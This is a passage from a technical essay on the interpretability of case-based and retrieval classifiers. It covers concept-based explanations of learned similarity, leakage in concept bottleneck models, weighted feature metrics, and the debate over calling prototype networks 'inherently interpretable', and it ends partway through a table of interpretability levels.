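The swap test used pairs of collages with different contents, such as a truck in one and a bird in the other. It subtracted the truck direction from the first embedding and added the bird direction, then did the reverse to the second. If the directions capture the classes, the two embeddings have traded contents and their similarity should stay the same. The median change was within 10% for cosine similarity and nearly always within 10% for straight-line distance, which the paper describes as about 90% recovery.

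This test can't show on its own that the directions matter, because an edit that did nothing would also leave the similarity the same. A second experiment provides evidence that they do. Removing shared concepts from one collage in each pair lowered cosine similarity in 91% to 95% of pairs, by an average of 7% to 21% depending on how much the collages differed.

They also compared the method with blurring or blanking part of the picture. An encoder may react to a black square itself, so the drop in similarity may not reflect what the square covered. Removing a direction kept the embeddings closer to those of real pictures. With DINOv2, the average unusualness score was 0.65, compared with 1.06 for the best picture edit. On photographs of clothing, this advantage appeared only with dictionaries of about 200 directions or more.

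### What linear recovery shows

In another test, Roberts and colleagues tried to predict similarity scores from the explanations. They took 3,000 random pairs of embeddings, computed 1,500 importances for each, and fitted a linear regression to 80% of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, the mean R² (the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for) was 0.94 for cosine similarity and 0.87 for straight-line distance. With an explanation made by blurring parts of the picture, the values were 0.73 and 0.82.

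This shows that the importances retain most of the information in the score, but not that the concepts are meaningful, because some of the recovery is built into the method. The paper proves that if the dictionary reconstructs both embeddings exactly and the similarity is a dot product, the importances always add up to twice the similarity, so halving their sum gives the exact score. In the watermark example, the importances of 8 and 1 add up to 9, which is twice the similarity of 4.5.

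The score is just as easy to recover from a dictionary whose directions don't stand for anything a person would name. If we replace the two directions with an equal mixture of watermark and lesion, and a second mixture in which the lesion counts negatively, both of length 1, the importances become 7.5 and 1.5, which again add up to 9.

With cosine similarity, the sum is no longer exact, because removing a concept also changes the embedding's length. In the example, the cosine similarity is 0.976 and the importances add up to about 1.35 instead of 1.95. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the R² of 0.94, so that result is some evidence that the importances track the score. But the result depends on the size of the dictionary. With 2,000 directions, R² for cosine similarity fell to −14.81, far worse than always guessing the average score. The likely cause is overfitting, since the regression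 had only 2,400 pairs to learn 2,000 weights from.

Random directions can do well on other tests too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on a language model while keeping some of their parts at or near random values. These scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also made artificial data from known features. In the more realistic of two versions, three of four standard autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of the features.

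### Groups, similar matches and CSIM

The explanation of one pair is a list of importances, so averaging the lists over many pairs explains a group. For a group $G$ of inputs,

$$e_G = \frac{2}{|G|(|G|-1)} \sum_{i<j} e(x_i, x_j),$$

where $e(x_i, x_j)$ is the full list for one pair. In a retrieval classifier, one could keep the query fixed and average over its neighbors. Roberts and colleagues did something similar with photographs of clothing and the encoder DINOv3. One group of photographs resembled the query mainly because of stripes, the neckline and a concept that seemed to represent the contrast between garment and background. A random sample from the group consisted of striped T-shirts.

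The contrast concept also ranked among the top five for a striped shirt and a striped blouse. A shopper would probably consider contrast irrelevant, and the researchers suggest removing its contribution or training the encoder further. Someone shown only a row of striped shirts wouldn't learn that contrast had contributed to the match.

The paper also uses the lists to find other pairs that match for the same reasons, by taking the dot product of two pairs' importances. Suppose a suspicious pair has importances of 8 for watermark and 1 for lesion. A pair with 6 and 2 scores 8 × 6 + 1 × 2 = 50, while a pair with 1 and 8 scores 16. A developer who found one match based on a watermark could search for more this way. The paper gives four examples from clothing, including stripes and necklines, but doesn't measure how often the method works.

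A related method, CSIM, replaces the metric instead of explaining it. Roberts, Velioglu and colleagues (2026), in *But Are These Images Conceptually Similar?*, compare two pictures by the cosine similarity of their activations:

$$\mathrm{CSIM}(x, x') = \frac{u(x)^\top u(x')}{\lVert u(x)\rVert\,\lVert u(x')\rVert}.$$

A user can then change the weight of each concept. Long-sleeved and short-sleeved garments had an average similarity of 0.50. Ignoring the sleeve concepts raised it to 0.59, and counting only those concepts lowered it to 0.09. Ignoring necklines raised the similarity of V-necks and crew necks only from 0.63 to 0.64, probably because patterns and other features dominated the score.

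CSIM still misses differences that the encoder misses. It gave a photograph and its grayscale copy a similarity of 0.997, which the researchers attribute to the embeddings. A person had to choose 59 usable concepts out of 100 for the steering experiments, and the researchers leave a comparison with human judgments to future work. If a classifier used CSIM to choose its neighbors, the activations would be part of its computation. With the original metric, a CSIM score would describe a metric the classifier didn't use.

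### Larger dictionaries and edited pictures

A direction may match a property in ordinary photographs only because the two tend to occur together. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested this by changing the pictures. They first matched directions to properties that people had annotated, such as a spotted breast. An image generator then edited bird photographs to change one property while keeping the bird's pose and the background. The score is

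$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the share of pictures in which the matched directions switched on, minus the share in which they switched off. Suppose that adding spots to 100 birds switches the "spotted" directions on in 40 pictures and off in 5, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.35. If the "solid" directions switch off in 30 pictures and on in 10, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.20 and the score is 0.55.

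For TopK, a common design, the dictionary matched the bird annotations better as it grew to 2,048 directions, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. When the researchers removed an object from everyday scenes, the response declined in the largest dictionaries for three of four designs. They recommend dictionaries of moderate size. On birds, simple classifiers trained on the same embeddings matched the annotations much better than any dictionary did, so the embeddings held information that the directions did not isolate.

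Large dictionaries can split one property among several directions. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a striped belly, which might become one direction for stripes and another for bellies. Splitting can distort a ranking by importance. If the watermark's importance of 8 were spread evenly over ten directions, each would get 0.8, and "lesion", at 1, would rank first.

### What the sum leaves out

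The sum of directions only approximates the embedding, and the remainder can affect which case is nearest. In the watermark example, *b*'s similarity was 0.5 higher than *c*'s. If the remainder added 0.6 to *c*'s similarity and nothing to *b*'s, *c* would be the nearest neighbor, and the importances would not show why.

Shorter explanations leave more of the embedding unexplained. Park and colleagues used an average of 32 active directions per passage, which left 19% of the variation in the embeddings unexplained. When they searched with the reconstructed embeddings, a standard measure of ranking quality fell from 0.411 to 0.328. With 128 active directions, 11% of the variation was unexplained and the measure was 0.371. One of Zaigrajew and colleagues' dictionaries left less than 1% unexplained, but about 17% of its 6,144 directions, or more than 1,000, were active for a typical picture.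 That is far more than anyone would read and several times the number of directions with validated names.

### Checking the names

A direction's name is a guess based on a few examples, usually the ones that activate it most. The name may not fit examples that activate the direction less, and it can be too narrow. In one of Roberts and colleagues' collages, removing the "truck" direction reduced the similarity to a collage that had a car instead of a truck. Trucks and cars share features such as wheels and windows, so the direction probably covered some of those too. The researchers expect less of this overlap in larger dictionaries.

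Automated tests can catch some bad names. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a method in which one language model writes a description of a direction and another uses it to predict which new texts will activate that direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), an independent model ranks the proposed description against four wrong ones for the same images. These tests check whether a name fits the activations, but a misleading name can also fit. If every malignant case in the data has a watermark, "malignant lesion" might predict the activations of a watermark direction very well.

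Finding a direction that matches a known feature isn't enough either. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that even if the match is perfect, the autoencoder may never activate that direction when the feature is present. The direction would then have zero importance for every pair.

Some tests of dictionaries have also failed. Chanin audited a standard set of benchmarks for language models, including one that measures how well removing directions reduces a classifier's reliance on a spurious correlation. In some settings, autoencoders scored lower on that benchmark the longer they trained. A good score on it would therefore be poor evidence that deleting a "ruler" direction had removed a shortcut.

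### Do these explanations close the gap?

The learned metric cannot be explained in concepts people can name. Region maps and concept importances offer explanations of it, but those explanations need checking too. A region map can show exactly how much each region contributes to the similarity score without identifying the property that matched. A concept list names properties, but it depends on a learned dictionary, leaves part of the metric unexplained, and may mislabel what the embedding directions respond to.

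The second account is still useful because it can raise a specific suspicion, such as that similarity depends on the contrast between a garment and its background, which someone looking only at the neighbors might never form. If a short list of named concepts proved reliable across many inputs, it would provide the explanation of the encoder that is missing according to the argument against these classifiers. Recovering the similarity score isn't enough to show that the concepts are reliable, because meaningless directions can recover it too.

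### Predicting which neighbors will change

A better test is to use the explanation to predict how an edit to the input will change its neighbors. If the explanation in the watermark example is right, erasing the watermark from photograph *a* should lower its similarity to *b* from 4.5 to 0.5 and leave its similarity to *c* at 4, so *c* should become the nearest neighbor. The tester then edits the photograph, encodes it again and repeats the search. If *b* is still nearest, either the explanation was wrong or the edit didn't remove what the direction responds to.

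Existing studies cover parts of this test. Zaigrajew and colleagues took the embedding of a picture of an Irish police car and raised the activation of a "germany" direction from 0.3 to 20 and then 30. The second-nearest neighbor became a German police car. The direction can therefore affect retrieval, but because they didn't change the picture itself, the experiment doesn't show which visible details activate the direction.

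*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) edits the pictures. Blurring the small region linked to a direction lowered that direction's activation by 0.310 on average, compared with 0.033 for a random region. It also lowered the score of the correct class by 0.478, compared with 0.080 for a random region. But the model was an ordinary classifier, so the experiment didn't measure changes in nearest neighbors.

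Park and colleagues come closest to testing a reader's understanding. They showed people a query, two passages and the named concepts active in each, and asked which passage the encoder had ranked higher. People were right 90% to 94% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Park and colleagues published no accuracy figures for people who saw only the passages, so the results don't show how much the concepts helped, and they didn't test edited passages.

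A full test combining these parts would have people predict an edited image's new neighbors before the search runs. The explanation would get credit only if people who saw it predicted more accurately than people who saw only the original neighbors. A third group could see explanations built from random directions, to check that any improvement came from the learned concepts. Some edits should change features the explanation treats as unimportant. If cropping out a ruler also replaced the neighbors that "watermark" was supposed to explain, the explanation would have missed part of the reason for the match.

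## Can similarity be built from features that people define?

Designers can build the metric from features that people have defined, instead of trying to explain a learned metric after training. This works well for data that already consist of named measurements, such as age or blood pressure. For images and free text, a neural network usually has to detect the features first, so part of the metric stays unexplained.

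### A weighted sum of similarities

Classical case-based reasoning systems compare two cases one feature at a time. The designer chooses a formula or table that gives each feature a local similarity, usually from 0 to 1, and assigns each feature a weight. The overall similarity is

$$S(x, x_i) = \sum_j w_j\, s_j(x, x_i), \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1,$$

where $s_j$ is the local similarity for feature $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. Here is an invented comparison of two patients.

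| Feature | Weight | Local similarity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Body mass index | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Age | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.77 |

Glucose supplies 58% of the score, and a doctor who thinks that is too much can say so.

Someone still has to decide how fast similarity should fall as two values move apart. In *Similarity Measure Development for Case-Based Reasoning*, Verma, Bach and Mork (2019) base this rate on the data. For each numerical feature, they choose a curve that drops to about 0.30 when two values differ by the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the data) and to about zero when they differ by the full range. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 and its interquartile range is 0.33, the curve $(1 - d)^3$ fits, where $d$ is the difference between the two values, since 0.67³ is about 0.30. For categories,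 they use a table in which a "high" level of knowledge has a similarity of 0.5 to "middle", 0.25 to "low" and 0 to "very low". These numbers are easy to read, but they are judgments, and another expert might choose different ones.

Two cases can have nearly the same total similarity to a query for different reasons. In a diabetes example from *On the Explanation of Similarity for Developing and Deploying CBR Systems*, the second and third most similar patients scored 0.62 and 0.60. The second matched the query mostly on glucose, while the third matched less well on glucose but better on body mass index. Bar charts of the weights and local similarities showed this difference. The charts are faithful because they show the terms that the system adds up.

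### Learned weights and local metrics

The weights can also come from training. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes this as learning a distance under which the nearest neighbors tend to classify accurately. A common choice is a Mahalanobis-type distance,

$$d_\Lambda(x, x_i) = (x - x_i)^\top \Lambda\, (x - x_i),$$

where training sets the matrix $\Lambda$. If $\Lambda$ is diagonal, it holds one weight per feature, and the distance is a weighted sum of squared differences. Otherwise it also has cross terms. Suppose two cases differ by 2 on one feature and 1 on another, both diagonal entries are 1, and the off-diagonal entry is −0.5. The distance is 4 + 1 − 2 = 3, and the −2 belongs to the two features jointly. With 30 features, a diagonal matrix has 30 weights to read and a full one has 465. Even diagonal weights are comparable only when the features share a scale, because switching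 a length from meters to centimeters changes its weight without changing any distance.

A single set of weights may not suit every case. In *Interpretable Locally Adaptive Nearest Neighbors*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2021) give each training case its own diagonal matrix of feature weights. When a neighbor has the right label, training raises its weights for the features on which it resembles the query. When the label is wrong, training does the opposite. The table gives the accuracy on four of their 14 datasets, with *k* = 5. LMNN is an older method that learns one matrix for all cases.

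| Dataset | Plain neighbors | LMNN | Local weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adrenal tumors | 82% | 81% | 88% |
| Breast cancer | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Radar signals from the ionosphere | 77% | 79% | 90% |
| Outdoor objects | 80% | 83% | 87% |

The local weights did at least as well as LMNN on 13 of the 14 datasets, so using a readable metric need not reduce accuracy on data like these. The experiments didn't include a deep encoder, though.

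Local weights also take longer to read. The breast cancer data have 569 cases and 30 features, so a model that stored every case would hold about 17,000 weights. A reader checking one prediction needs only the 150 that belong to the five neighbors. But each neighbor's distance is calculated with its own weights, so a case with a low weight on tumor size can count as "near" a patient whose tumor is much larger.

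*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) argues that standard distances on tabular features miss functional similarity, meaning whether two cases are equivalent for the decision. For example, a difference in dose may matter for infants but hardly at all for adults, and a single fixed weight on dose can't express that. The paper recommends measuring distance between a network's internal embeddings instead. That might produce better neighbors, but similarity would again depend on an unexplained encoder.

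### Neighbors in concept space

A photograph doesn't come with values for features such as "irregular border", but a network can be trained to predict them. A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts like this one and then uses only those predictions to choose a label. A retrieval classifier can store each case's concept scores and search for the cases with the closest scores. The reader can then see that a stored lesion matched because both lesions have irregular borders and several colors.

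For text, the concepts can be yes/no questions. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a text by the answers to thousands of these questions. A sentence about a study of exercise might get 1 for "Is it about health?", 0 for "Is it about politics?" and 1 for "Does it describe research?". Two texts are similar if the answers for them are similar.

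The models that detect these features are still opaque. Oda and colleagues embed each text with a conventional encoder and use regression models to predict the answers from that embedding, so a reader knows what each number is supposed to mean but not how the system arrived at it. However, the reader can check each answer separately. Looking at a lesion to see whether its border is irregular is much easier than working out why two embeddings are close.

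A detector named after a concept can still fail to find that concept in new inputs. In *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (2025), a pacemaker detector taken from a single medical image failed to highlight the pacemaker in others. The paper's method learns several prototypes for each concept from many images, and these located pacemakers better.

Some searches use concepts only to choose which parts of an embedding to compare. *Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025) first finds the concepts that best describe the query, then compares only the neurons linked to them. This cut the comparison from about 1.7 million numbers to 300. Precision was almost unchanged among the top three neighbors (0.467 compared with 0.471) but fell from 0.231 to 0.194 among the top ten. The metric remains latent because the search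 still compares neuron values. The dictionaries of Zaigrajew and colleagues also allow a search by concept, but those concepts come from a separate step after training.

### How unintended information leaks through concept scores

A concept score can also reflect things other than the concept. Suppose a detector gives lesions with irregular borders a score of 0.90 when there is no ruler in the picture and 0.98 or more when there is. The query and two stored cases, A and B, all have irregular borders. The query has a ruler and scores 0.99, A has a ruler and scores 0.98, and B has no ruler and scores 0.90. A is nearer to the query than B (0.01 compared with 0.09) because of the ruler, but the display would give "irregular border" as the reason for the match.

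Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one kind, task leakage, by the condition

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

where $C_i$ is the true concept, $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's representation of it, $Y$ is the label, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In the other kind, inter-concept leakage, the scores for two concepts reveal more about each other than the true concepts do.

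Leakage can make a model more accurate than the best possible classifier that uses only the true concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as this difference in accuracy. If border shape were the only concept and allowed at most 70% accuracy, a model with 85% accuracy would have 15 points of leakage. This measure can miss leakage in a model whose detectors make many mistakes, because the model's accuracy may stay below the maximum.

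Leakage also undermines corrections. When a person changes a score from 0.90 to 1, the new value contains only what the person meant, without the hidden signal. The same paper warns that such corrections can make a leaking model less accurate.

A low leakage score can also mean that the concepts explain little about the prediction. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs in a single training run. Task leakage was 0.052 for the basic concept bottleneck model, 0.098 and 0.108 for two designs with richer concept representations, and 0.002 for a fourth. The fourth scored so low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

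Rounding every score to yes or no is a partial remedy. In the lesion example, A and B would tie on border shape, and other concepts would decide between them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an ad hoc limit on how much information gets through. Rounding also discards real differences, such as how irregular a border is, and it can't help when the ruler changes the answer from no to yes.

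### What the labels cost

Training a detector requires examples with known answers, which are rare for medical images, according to *Content-Based 3D Image Retrieval and a ColBERT-Inspired Re-ranking for Tumor Flagging*. Earlier image search engines used hand-designed visual features, which often lost important detail. *Content-Based Medical Image Retrieval and Intelligent Interactive Visual Browser for Medical Education* suggests that the need for expert annotation may even be preventing hospitals from building large shared collections.

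The largest version of Oda and colleagues' system has 13,914 questions, and each detector learns from answers about 100 texts, which makes about 1.4 million answers. A person taking ten seconds per answer would need almost 3,900 hours. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o mini, write and answer the questions. This saves labor, but the detectors learn to predict the language model's answers, including its mistakes.

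### Attributable visual similarity learning

One compromise is to make the metric traceable without naming its parts. *Attributable Visual Similarity Learning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) compares two pictures at several layers of a network. Early layers respond to details such as texture, and later ones to larger structures. The method works in four steps.

1. At each layer, it computes an embedding of each picture and takes the squared difference for every number in the embeddings. Each squared difference is a "similarity node", and a smaller value means greater similarity.
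2. It links nodes in neighboring layers if their heatmaps highlight the same areas.
3. It estimates how reliable each node is from how sharply its heatmaps focus on particular regions in the two pictures.
4. Starting from the lowest layer, it corrects unreliable nodes using the linked nodes one layer below, then adds up the corrected nodes of the top layer.

The correction is a weighted average:

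$$\hat{\delta}_i = p_i\,\delta_i + (1 - p_i) \sum_j \omega_{ij}\,\hat{\delta}_j.$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the node's original value, $p_i$ is its reliability, the $\hat{\delta}_j$ are the corrected values one layer below, and the link weights $\omega_{ij}$ add up to 1. Suppose a node has a value of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.25, and two equally weighted nodes below it have values of 0.2 and 0.4. The corrected value is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.425. More than half of it comes from the lower layer.

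The total is a weighted sum of nodes from all the layers, so a developer can trace how much each node contributed. Zhang and colleagues found that the method made several existing similarity models more accurate on photographs of birds, cars and products. But people don't define the nodes, so apart from some clues from their heatmaps and layers, the nodes are as hard to interpret as the numbers in an ordinary embedding.

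### The accuracy cost on text

The clearest comparisons between readable and latent metrics on the same data come from text. In *LDIR*, Wang, Shen and Huang (2025) tested many kinds of embedding on seven datasets of human similarity ratings and six search tasks. The table gives the average scores, where 100 is perfect. The last column gives the average number of words or "yes" answers that two texts share. A reader would have to go through all of these to understand one similarity score.

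| Text representation | Agreement with human ratings | Search quality | Shared items to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 56.22 | 23.95 | 6 |
| Yes/no questions (CQG-MBQA) | 77.60 | 29.97 | 449 |
| Similarity to 500 anchor texts (LDIR) | 82.82 | 46.68 | not comparable |
| Ordinary embedding (AngIE) | 85.93 | 56.19 | not readable |

*A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024), which introduced CQG-MBQA, describes it as matching many black-box models. That is fair for older encoders on the human ratings. But CQG-MBQA scores 8 points lower than AngIE on the ratings and 26 points lower on search, which is closer to what a retrieval classifier does. BM25, a traditional formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, is simpler and also readable, and it did better on search than CQG-MBQA's yes/no questions, with a score of 43.23.

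Wang and colleagues' own method, LDIR, loses less accuracy but is less readable. It represents a text by its similarity to each of 500 stored anchor texts, as measured by an ordinary encoder. The title of a paper on recognizing names in text scored 0.76 against an anchor on the same subject and 0.36 against one about antennas. The scores show which anchors a text is close to, but the encoder's measure of closeness is still unexplained.

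Reading 449 shared answers for one pair of texts isn't practical. Oda and colleagues arrange their questions in levels, from general to specific. Going from 3,462 questions to 13,914 improved accuracy only slightly but greatly increased the number of shared answers. They also shorten the list of shared answers by replacing specific questions with general ones. In one example, "Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions?" became "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?", which isn't quite the same question. The similarity score still uses the original answers, so the shorter list is a summary of the computation and can be inaccurate.

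Their results also show a conflict between classifying accurately and labeling features correctly. Accuracy was highest when the system counted an answer as "yes" at an estimated probability above about 30%. Oda and colleagues warn that if this threshold is too low, the system will record "yes" where a person would say "no". A feature's name then no longer reliably indicates what the feature contributes.

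### A readable metric can still be wrong

People can define the wrong features. Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026) look for malicious changes to chip designs in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, using five measurements of each logic gate, such as its distance from the nearest output. A tree-based classifier makes the predictions, and the five nearest training gates are used to explain each one afterward, so the study doesn't compare similarity based on defined features with similarity based on learned ones. The neighbors' weighted vote agreed with the prediction by 96.5% on average, but by only 75.3% on the malicious gates, which were 72 of the 11,392 tested.

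The features worked well within one family of similar circuits, with an F1 score of 0.80 when the researchers held out one circuit at a time, but the score was 0.06 for larger circuits with other designs. Whitten and colleagues attribute the failure to the measurements, which depend heavily on the size and wiring of the whole circuit. A neighbor search on the same five numbers would probably have the same problem. But because the features have definitions, the researchers could identify a likely cause and propose ranking each gate relative to others in its circuit, though they haven't tested this yet.

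D2Neighbors, the defect detector that compares pixels, also had a readable formula and still relied on irrelevant detail. But a readable metric gives people a chance to find the mistake and change it directly. For example, the harmless-looking lesion with a ruler had a lesion score of 0.1. Suppose a system weights the ruler at 0.6 and the lesion score at 0.4, and calculates the local similarity of two lesion scores as 1 minus their difference.

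| Stored case | Label | Similarity with ruler weight 0.6 | Similarity with ruler weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | malignant | 0.12 + 0.60 = 0.72 | 0.30 |
| B | malignant | 0.04 + 0.60 = 0.64 | 0.10 |
| C | benign | 0.36 + 0 = 0.36 | 0.90 |
| D | benign | 0.40 + 0 = 0.40 | 1.00 |

With the first weights, the two nearest cases are A and B, and the prediction is malignant. A dermatologist can find the problem by reading the weight on the ruler feature, without needing an unusual test image to reveal it. If the dermatologist sets that weight to zero and gives the lesion score the full weight, C and D become the nearest cases and the prediction changes to benign.

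As with rejected prototypes, another feature may have the same effect as the ruler. If the system also records which clinic took each photograph, and only the cancer clinic uses rulers, the dermatologist would have to set the clinic's weight to zero too.

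## Do case-based classifiers deserve to be called inherently interpretable?

Case-based classifiers deserve to be called inherently interpretable if the term means only that the displayed cases helped produce the prediction. If it means that a person can explain why the model chose those cases, or can anticipate its next prediction, a classifier with a deep encoder doesn't qualify, though one that compares a few named features may. Much of the dispute arises because researchers use the same term for all of these claims.

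### The case for the label

Rudin argues that a second model built to explain a black box post hoc can't match it everywhere, because a perfect match would make the black box unnecessary. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one prediction in ten, and the user doesn't know which ones. An inherently interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is part of its computation.

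For tables of data, interpretability often means using few terms, but an image classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. Rudin therefore asks how people explain such decisions to each other. A bird expert points to parts of the picture and says why they matter, so a network is interpretable in this sense if it really decides by comparing parts. In ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped to develop, the prototypes and their weighted similarities are "the actual computations of the model".

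Chen and colleagues want a form of interpretability that matches how people describe their own thinking. They limit their claim to the network's reasoning process and don't measure whether its individual units are interpretable. Li and colleagues described the explanations from their earlier prototype network as faithful to what the network computes. They also credited the network's accuracy to its adaptive latent space, the part that makes similarity hard to explain.

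In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and five co-authors accept that a person may not understand the encoder's full mapping from a picture to its features. But they argue that the person may be able to check by eye that the network has extracted a particular feature, and that the remaining calculation is simple enough to follow.

This check works when the wrong feature is easy to see. One of their examples is a prototype that responds to text on mammograms, such as a patient's ID, which a doctor could recognize and reject. The check fails when the right and wrong features appear in the same patch. Suppose a prototype shows a lesion beside a ruler, and the network matches it to another in the query. A dermatologist could confirm that the lesions matched even if the network had responded only to the ruler.

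Rudin makes a similar criticism of heatmaps, which show which part of a picture a network uses but not how it uses that part. In one example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. A prototype gives the reader a second picture to compare, which narrows the possible reasons for the match but doesn't identify the property that mattered.

In *This Looks Like Those* (2023), Ma, Zhao and colleagues, including Chen and Rudin, try to further narrow down what a prototype responds to by showing several training patches for each one. If the patches differ in shape but are all the same shade of blue, a reader can guess that the prototype responds to the color. Guessing is harder when the patches have several things in common, such as a lesion and a ruler.

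### The case against it

Baniecki and Biecek call the interpretability of prototype networks superficial because the networks compare embeddings from an encoder that nobody can interpret. They credit Hoffmann and colleagues with raising this objection first. The bird classifier that worked with car parts and the head prototype that matched a stomach support the objection. Soria and colleagues separately object to the phrase "interpretable by design" because inputs with the same displayed explanation can get different predictions.

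People who work on prototype networks accept many of the facts behind these objections. Schlinge and colleagues describe the encoder as often a pre-trained black box, yet present prototype networks as a possible way around the drawbacks of post hoc explanations. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers, list three reasons for calling ProtoPNet inherently interpretable:

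- Its final layer is a simple linear model.
- Its decision depends only on the prototypes.
- The prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data.

These networks do use prototypes and a linear layer to calculate their predictions, but it is much less certain that the prototypes are meaningful. The survey itself gives reasons for doubt. Some prototypes capture the background, and others cover so much of a picture that a reader can't tell which part matters, as in a model that predicts house prices from photographs of neighborhoods. The similarity score also doesn't show whether the network compared shape, color or texture. Elhadri and colleagues still call these networks intrinsically interpretable, so they and the critics disagree less about how the networks behave than about whether a readable final calculation is enough to call them interpretable.

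### Three kinds of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton warned about this kind of disagreement and argued that anyone who calls a model interpretable should choose a specific definition and show that the model meets it. The table applies his three kinds of transparency to neighbor voting.

| Kind | What it requires | Few plain features | Deep embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
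| Simulatability | a person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time | yes, with a small store | no |
| Decomposability | every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning | yes | no |
| Algorithmic transparency | people understand how the learning algorithm behaves | yes, since there is almost nothing to train | not for the encoder's training |

Later writers loosened the definition of algorithmic transparency. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines it as understanding the procedure that produces the output. Neighbor voting qualifies because it has a clear procedure, which is to find the most similar case and copy its label. Billa and colleagues also put k-nearest neighbors in this category rather than among the simulatable or decomposable models, even though they tested it on ordinary tabular features.

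*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) explains how neighbor voting can lose the other two kinds of transparency. A very large *k* makes the vote too long for a person to work through, and complex features or distances make its parts hard to understand. Only the procedure remains transparent. A retrieval classifier with a deep encoder can meet the looser standard of having a clear procedure, but so can an ordinary deep network, because its steps are also known exactly and are mostly multiplications and additions.

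### Four claims behind the label

The table replaces the label "inherently interpretable" with four specific claims and shows which ones hold for a retrieval classifier with each kind of metric.

| Claim | Few plain features | Named concepts | Deep embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The displayed cases entered the computation | yes | yes | yes |
| The displayed cases settle the prediction | depends on the display | depends on the display | depends on the display |
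| A person can say why the model chose them | yes | down to the concept scores | only tentatively |
| A person can predict the label of a new input | yes, by calculation | if the detectors score it as the person would | not reliably |

**The displayed cases entered the computation.** This is true of any retrieval classifier that shows its voters, whatever its metric, and it is the claim that Rudin's argument supports best. It is false when the neighbors are added post hoc to another model. Among prototype networks, ProtoPNet compares the query with the training patches it displays, but the pictures that illustrate PIP-Net's prototypes are only inputs that happen to activate them, so they needn't have played any part in the prediction.

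Whether the displayed cases determine the prediction depends on what the display leaves out, as in the penguin example, and not on whether anyone understands the metric.

**A person can say why the model chose those cases.** If the model uses a few plain features, a person can read the reason off the distance formula. If it uses named concepts, a person can trace the choice only to the concept scores. If it uses a deep encoder, region maps and concept dictionaries can only suggest reasons to test.

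**A person can predict the label of a new input.** Suppose a classifier copies the label of the single nearest case, and patients have two features, age and blood pressure, each scaled from 0 to 1. The store holds a sick patient at (0.5, 0.8) and a healthy one at (0.4, 0.3). For a new patient at (0.5, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.04 to the sick patient and 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 to the healthy one, so the prediction is "sick". The reader can also work out when the prediction would change. For a patient of the same age with blood pressure $b$, the two distances are equal when

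$$(b - 0.8)^2 = 0.01 + (b - 0.3)^2,$$

which gives $b = 0.54$. Below that value the prediction is "healthy", and the reader knows this without running the classifier.

Suppose the second number is a detector's score for how irregular a lesion's border is, and the two stored cases are a malignant and a benign lesion. A dermatologist looks at a new lesion, estimates its score as 0.6, which is above the boundary of 0.54, and expects "malignant". If the detector gives 0.5 because the photograph has no ruler, the prediction is "benign". If both numbers come from a deep encoder, the boundary is the same, but nobody can tell by looking at a photograph which side of it the embedding will fall on.

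People can sometimes predict a model's behavior without being able to explain it. A technician who has watched a classifier for months may know which pictures it gets wrong but not why. The reverse also happens, as when someone knows which features a metric uses but not their weights.

Defenders could reply that their definition requires less than this. *Interpretable Machine Learning* defines an interpretable model as one with constraints that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to models with only light constraints. A retrieval classifier arguably qualifies, since its neighbors can reveal a mislabeled case that an ordinary network would not show. But "easier to understand" means easier than other models, and a reader may take "inherently interpretable" to mean that people can understand the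 whole prediction.

The 2021 survey distinguishes fully interpretable models, whose complete calculations people can understand, from partially interpretable ones. "Partially interpretable" is a more accurate term than "inherently interpretable" for a case-based classifier with a deep encoder, because people can follow the vote but not how the model measures similarity.

### A scale from opaque to distance-based

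*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) proposes replacing the yes-or-no label with levels, ranking classifiers by how they use the training cases.

| Level | Name | How the model makes a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opaque | by any function of the input and the training data |
| 1 | Mechanistic | by a weighted average of the training labels |
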